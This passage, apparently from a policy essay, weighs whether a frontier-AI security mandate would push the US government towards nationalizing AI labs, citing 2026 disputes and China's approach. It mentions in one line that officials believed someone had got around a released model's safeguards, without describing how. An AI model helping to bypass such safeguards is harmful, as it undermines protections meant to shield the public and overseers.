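*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds the political argument that a common standard would make government pressure easier for labs to resist. Without one, each lab negotiates with the government alone, and a company already in trouble with officials has little power to refuse them. RUSI was discussing who may use frontier models, but the argument also applies to security. If an official called a lab unsafe, the lab could point to the statutory inspection it had just passed.

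### Why a mandate might lead to one

The Cairo Review also describes how the government could move towards a takeover in steps. The government would first demand information through reports, tests and security rules, then require permission for some training and releases, and then bring selected models into secure facilities and classified programmes. It would seriously consider seizing a lab only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. The regime that Mitch and colleagues designed would already require labs to register their models and let officials suspend training. An SL5 standard would add the secure buildings and vetted staff.

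Kalash, who thought nationalization had already begun, and David Sacks, who feared a fusion of corporate and government power, both worried about this kind of gradual change. They got some evidence for it in the summer of 2026, when President Trump signed an order on 2 June asking labs to show the government their models before release. The order was voluntary and disclaimed any intention to create a licensing system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the administration had cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which commentators considered a victory for the industry.

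Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) relayed a report that models under review would stay in high-security environments, where the labs' own employees would have limited access to them. If so, a lab that volunteered a model for review could lose some use of it for a month. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) described the administration's new attitude as "custodial".

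However, all this happened without a security mandate. The government drew closer to the labs because their models had become more dangerous, improvising as it went. A statute might speed up this process by giving officials new powers, or slow it down by defining the limits of those powers.

The earlier test for a takeover helps to compare the two predictions. A mandate would reduce the security gained from ownership, but it would also make a takeover cheaper, because the staff would already have clearances and officials would know the buildings and networks. In the invented case where the mandate works well, ownership lowers the risk of theft by 72 percentage points before the mandate and by 12 points after it:

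72 ÷ 12 = 6

The drawbacks of a takeover would have to fall to a sixth of their present size for the security argument to be as strong as before. That seems unlikely, since a mandate would do little to reduce the largest ones, such as compensation, the loss of researchers and the concentration of power. If the mandate works poorly, the gain from ownership is still 42 points, and the drawbacks would need to fall by only about 42 per cent. A weak mandate is therefore more likely to lead to nationalization than a strong one, because it prepares the labs for a takeover while leaving most of the danger in place.

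### Reasons that better security would not remove

Most of the pressure for state control in 2026 had little to do with theft.

| Reason for state control | Where it arose in 2026 | What might satisfy it without ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Military use without the lab's limits | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Buying from another lab, or a compulsory order |
| Authority over release | The restriction on Fable 5 | A licensing law |
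| A public share of the profits | Proposals from Senator Sanders and President Trump | A tax or a minority stake |
| Rescue of a failing lab | Schneier and Sanders's August essay | A sale to another company |
| Fear of superintelligence | A clause in draft legislation | A legal power to stop training |

#### Military access

Anthropic had passed the government's security vetting before the Pentagon turned against it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to drop all its limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal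 autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Anthropic's executives and gave them three days to accept "all lawful uses". If they refused, he would either blacklist the company as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential and compel its services. The two sides disagreed about what the military could do with the model, and Hegseth did not say that Anthropic's models were insecure, so a security mandate could not have prevented the dispute.

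The outcome is also evidence against the idea that clearances lead naturally to a takeover. When the deadline passed, the administration apparently dropped the threat of compulsion, as the legal news site Lawfare reported, and instead blacklisted Anthropic, a lab it had already cleared. Hegseth had told the executives that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. He might have chosen compulsion if only one lab had had a good enough model.

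The courts have since disagreed about the blacklisting. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted in the order that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. A week later Under Secretary Emil Michael insisted that Anthropic was still blacklisted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

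On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that a restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

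#### Authority over release

The government restricted Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it. Officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and public reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business had alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction. The government soon withdrew the order, but The Cairo Review points out that nobody had settled who may decide whether a model is safe to release.

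A lab can accept strict security requirements and still want to decide for itself whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports a legal duty to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. It also supports compulsory government tests of the most capable models, but the testers could not block a release. If the testers missed their deadline, the lab could go ahead with the release.

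Under an SL5 mandate, an official who decided which models needed SL5 would also be deciding which ones the public could use. Labs would therefore have good reason to fight over where that line was drawn.

In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, just after saying that the AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would in effect police themselves. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists the force's members as Clayton, Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the force would have.

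The force's membership may matter more than its name. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the AI blogger Zvi described a struggle between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should supervise frontier models. An intelligence chief now leads the force, and none of its four members comes from Commerce, where the main bills in Congress would put the regulator. There was still no public law on how officials should decide the secret reviews that VandeHei reported in December.

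#### Public benefit and bankruptcy

A perfectly secure lab could still keep all its profits, so a security mandate would not satisfy people who want the public to share in them. The government has become used to owning shares. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the libertarian Cato Institute that the Trump administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies by June. Senator Sanders's fund would go beyond passive investment, because its shares would carry votes and board seats. A government with a large stake might also become a worse regulator, since expensive security rules would lower the value of its own shares.

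Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandoned them. Their August essay on Schneier on Security argues that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, partly because Chinese competitors release similar models for free. Under their proposal, if the companies failed, the government would turn their research divisions into national laboratories, run their data centres like public utilities, and move staff to civil service pay.

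Schneier and Sanders's plan conflicts with a government takeover for security reasons. They want the most important models to be open and transparent, while a government worried about spies would keep them secret. The term "national lab" can therefore describe almost opposite policies.

Anthropic listed its shares in November, so investors had not abandoned it. But a mandate could make a government rescue more likely. If meeting SL5 took a third of a lab's budget, as Ladish guessed, a barely profitable company might fail and ask the government for help. Subsidies for secure buildings would reduce that risk. Ackerman, who also wants public ownership, has ruled out any bailout.

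#### Superintelligence

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill mentioned nationalization in connection with superintelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a hostile commentary, says the draft would direct the Energy Department to study nationalization. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not mention nationalization in its summary of the draft, released in March, but describes a programme in the department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

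Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed a testing programme of the same name in the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would have the department propose forms of oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise. The model's capabilities would trigger this planning, however well the lab protected the model.

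### How China controls its labs without owning them

China's government has much more power over private companies than the US government does, but it has not taken over the country's leading AI labs. The Cairo Review calls its approach "state steering". Developers must register their models, and officials can direct these companies through data rules, cybersecurity reviews, government purchases and access to computing power. State-owned companies build large computing centres and draw private labs into national projects.

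Beijing has good reasons to stop short of nationalization. Its labs depend on ambitious young engineers, commercial customers and fast experiments, and a takeover could drive away the people who make them successful. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider nationalization only in extreme circumstances, such as a war over Taiwan, a major AI disaster, or an important lab's refusal to follow official guidance. Even then, officials would probably begin with tighter licences and direct instructions.

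Theft has played a smaller part in Chinese policy because the best-known Chinese models are free to download, but this may be changing. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to the country's most advanced models. The officials were also considering whether to use national security law against people who steal or leak AI technology. In April, regulators had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus.

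China's example shows that a state can control labs closely for years without buying them, which weakens the prediction that control leads to ownership. It is less reassuring to people who oppose nationalization because they fear state power, since Beijing gets much of that power without ownership. The example may also apply poorly to the United States, where a company can sue the government, as Anthropic did. A government that kept losing in court might find ownership more attractive than would a government that could just give labs instructions.

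Security rules in the United States or China can also push the other country towards nationalizing its labs. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington would not let a private company's values limit its use of AI. American analysts often assume that Chinese labs effectively belong to the state already. If the United States moved its best models into guarded buildings staffed by people with security clearances, Beijing might see a weapons programme and tighten its hold on its own labs. Washington could then cite that as a reason to take more control of American labs.

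### What a confirmed theft would do

Nobody knows how the US government would react if spies stole a model from a lab that was following a mandate. It has responded to past security failures in different ways. After Chinese hackers took aircraft designs from defence contractors, the Pentagon required contractors to protect unclassified files better but left the companies private. The government went further with airport security. Before the hijackings of 11 September 2001, private contractors screened American passengers under federal rules. Two months after the attacks, Congress gave the job to a new federal agency but left the airlines private. If a model were stolen, Congress might likewise put federal staff in charge of the weights without taking over the rest of the lab.

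The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards a takeover: a model with alarming abilities, a major training run that officials learned about too late, military dependence on frontier AI, and a geopolitical shock. Theft is not on the list, but it could lead to a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A mandate would make it harder for a lab to surprise officials, but secure sites and cleared staff could make the armed forces more dependent on the lab's models.

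A mandate could increase the number of thefts the public hears about even while it reduced the number that took place. Suppose that the risk of theft is 80 per cent under voluntary security, but that labs discover and disclose only a tenth of thefts. Under a mandate the risk falls to 20 per cent, but inspectors and reporting rules bring 60 per cent of thefts to light. The chance of a publicly confirmed theft is then:

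Voluntary security: 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%

Mandate: 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%

Critics would say that the mandate had made matters worse, although it had cut the risk of theft by three quarters.

A theft would still be some evidence that the rules were failing. Suppose that experts thought it equally likely that the mandate worked well, with a 20 per cent risk of theft, or poorly, with a 50 per cent risk. After one theft, the chance that it works poorly would be:

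(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 71%

The expected risk over the next period of the same length would rise from 35 to 41 per cent. If a state project had an 8 per cent risk, state ownership would reduce the risk by 33 points instead of 27. That is a moderate change, and a takeover could protect only later models.

How a theft happened should matter more to the case for nationalization than the fact that it happened. If spies used a hidden flaw in a chip that every lab buys, a state project would probably have had the same flaw. If they bribed an employee whom the government had vetted, the theft would weaken the case for government vetting as much as the case for private ownership. Supporters of a takeover would have a much better argument if the company had hidden a known weakness from inspectors.

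Politicians under pressure may not wait for these details, and intelligence agencies may want to keep them secret. A mandate would be more likely to survive if Congress decided in advance who would investigate a theft and what the government could do during the investigation. For example, Congress could let the regulator disconnect a lab's network for 30 days, so that the president would not have to choose between doing nothing and seizing the company.

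### What AI safety advocates have argued

People who worry about catastrophic accidents with AI disagree about state control. Some welcome laws that prepare for it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the website of MIRI, a group concerned with extinction risks from AI, called the bill "an exciting step" because it would make developers disclose information about their systems and help the government understand what was coming. The post gives its author's own view. Someone who thinks humanity may need to stop AI development has reason to want a government that knows where the most capable models are and can halt their training.

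Others, including Hastings-Woodhouse and Edouard Harris, want to prepare for a national project without necessarily asking for one. The practical argument is that a government acting in a crisis would probably use whatever plan already existed. But a detailed plan could also make a takeover easier and more respectable.

A mandate suits Forethought and Ladish fairly well, because neither wanted a monopoly. Advocates who want to slow AI down may like the delays from strict security, but they would have to consider whether a Chinese lab would use the time to catch up.

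These groups could all support a security mandate and still disagree about what it should say. How much of it is secret matters a lot. RUSI compares the June order, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government sees early, with the EU AI Act, which publicly sets out the regulator's right to inspect models. Journalists, courts and rival experts can check a public rule much more easily than a classified one. Foreign spies could also learn from a public threshold which models the government considers most valuable, but they could probably guess that anyway.

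Outside testers are another likely source of conflict. RUSI found that independent evaluators need deeper access as models become more capable, but a security standard is meant to limit how many people have access. The EU's code calls for labs to give evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. An American mandate could let vetted outsiders run tests inside a secure site and publish their conclusions after a check for secrets. Without such a provision, a rule intended to stop Chinese spies could also exclude the people most likely to notice that a model was dangerous.
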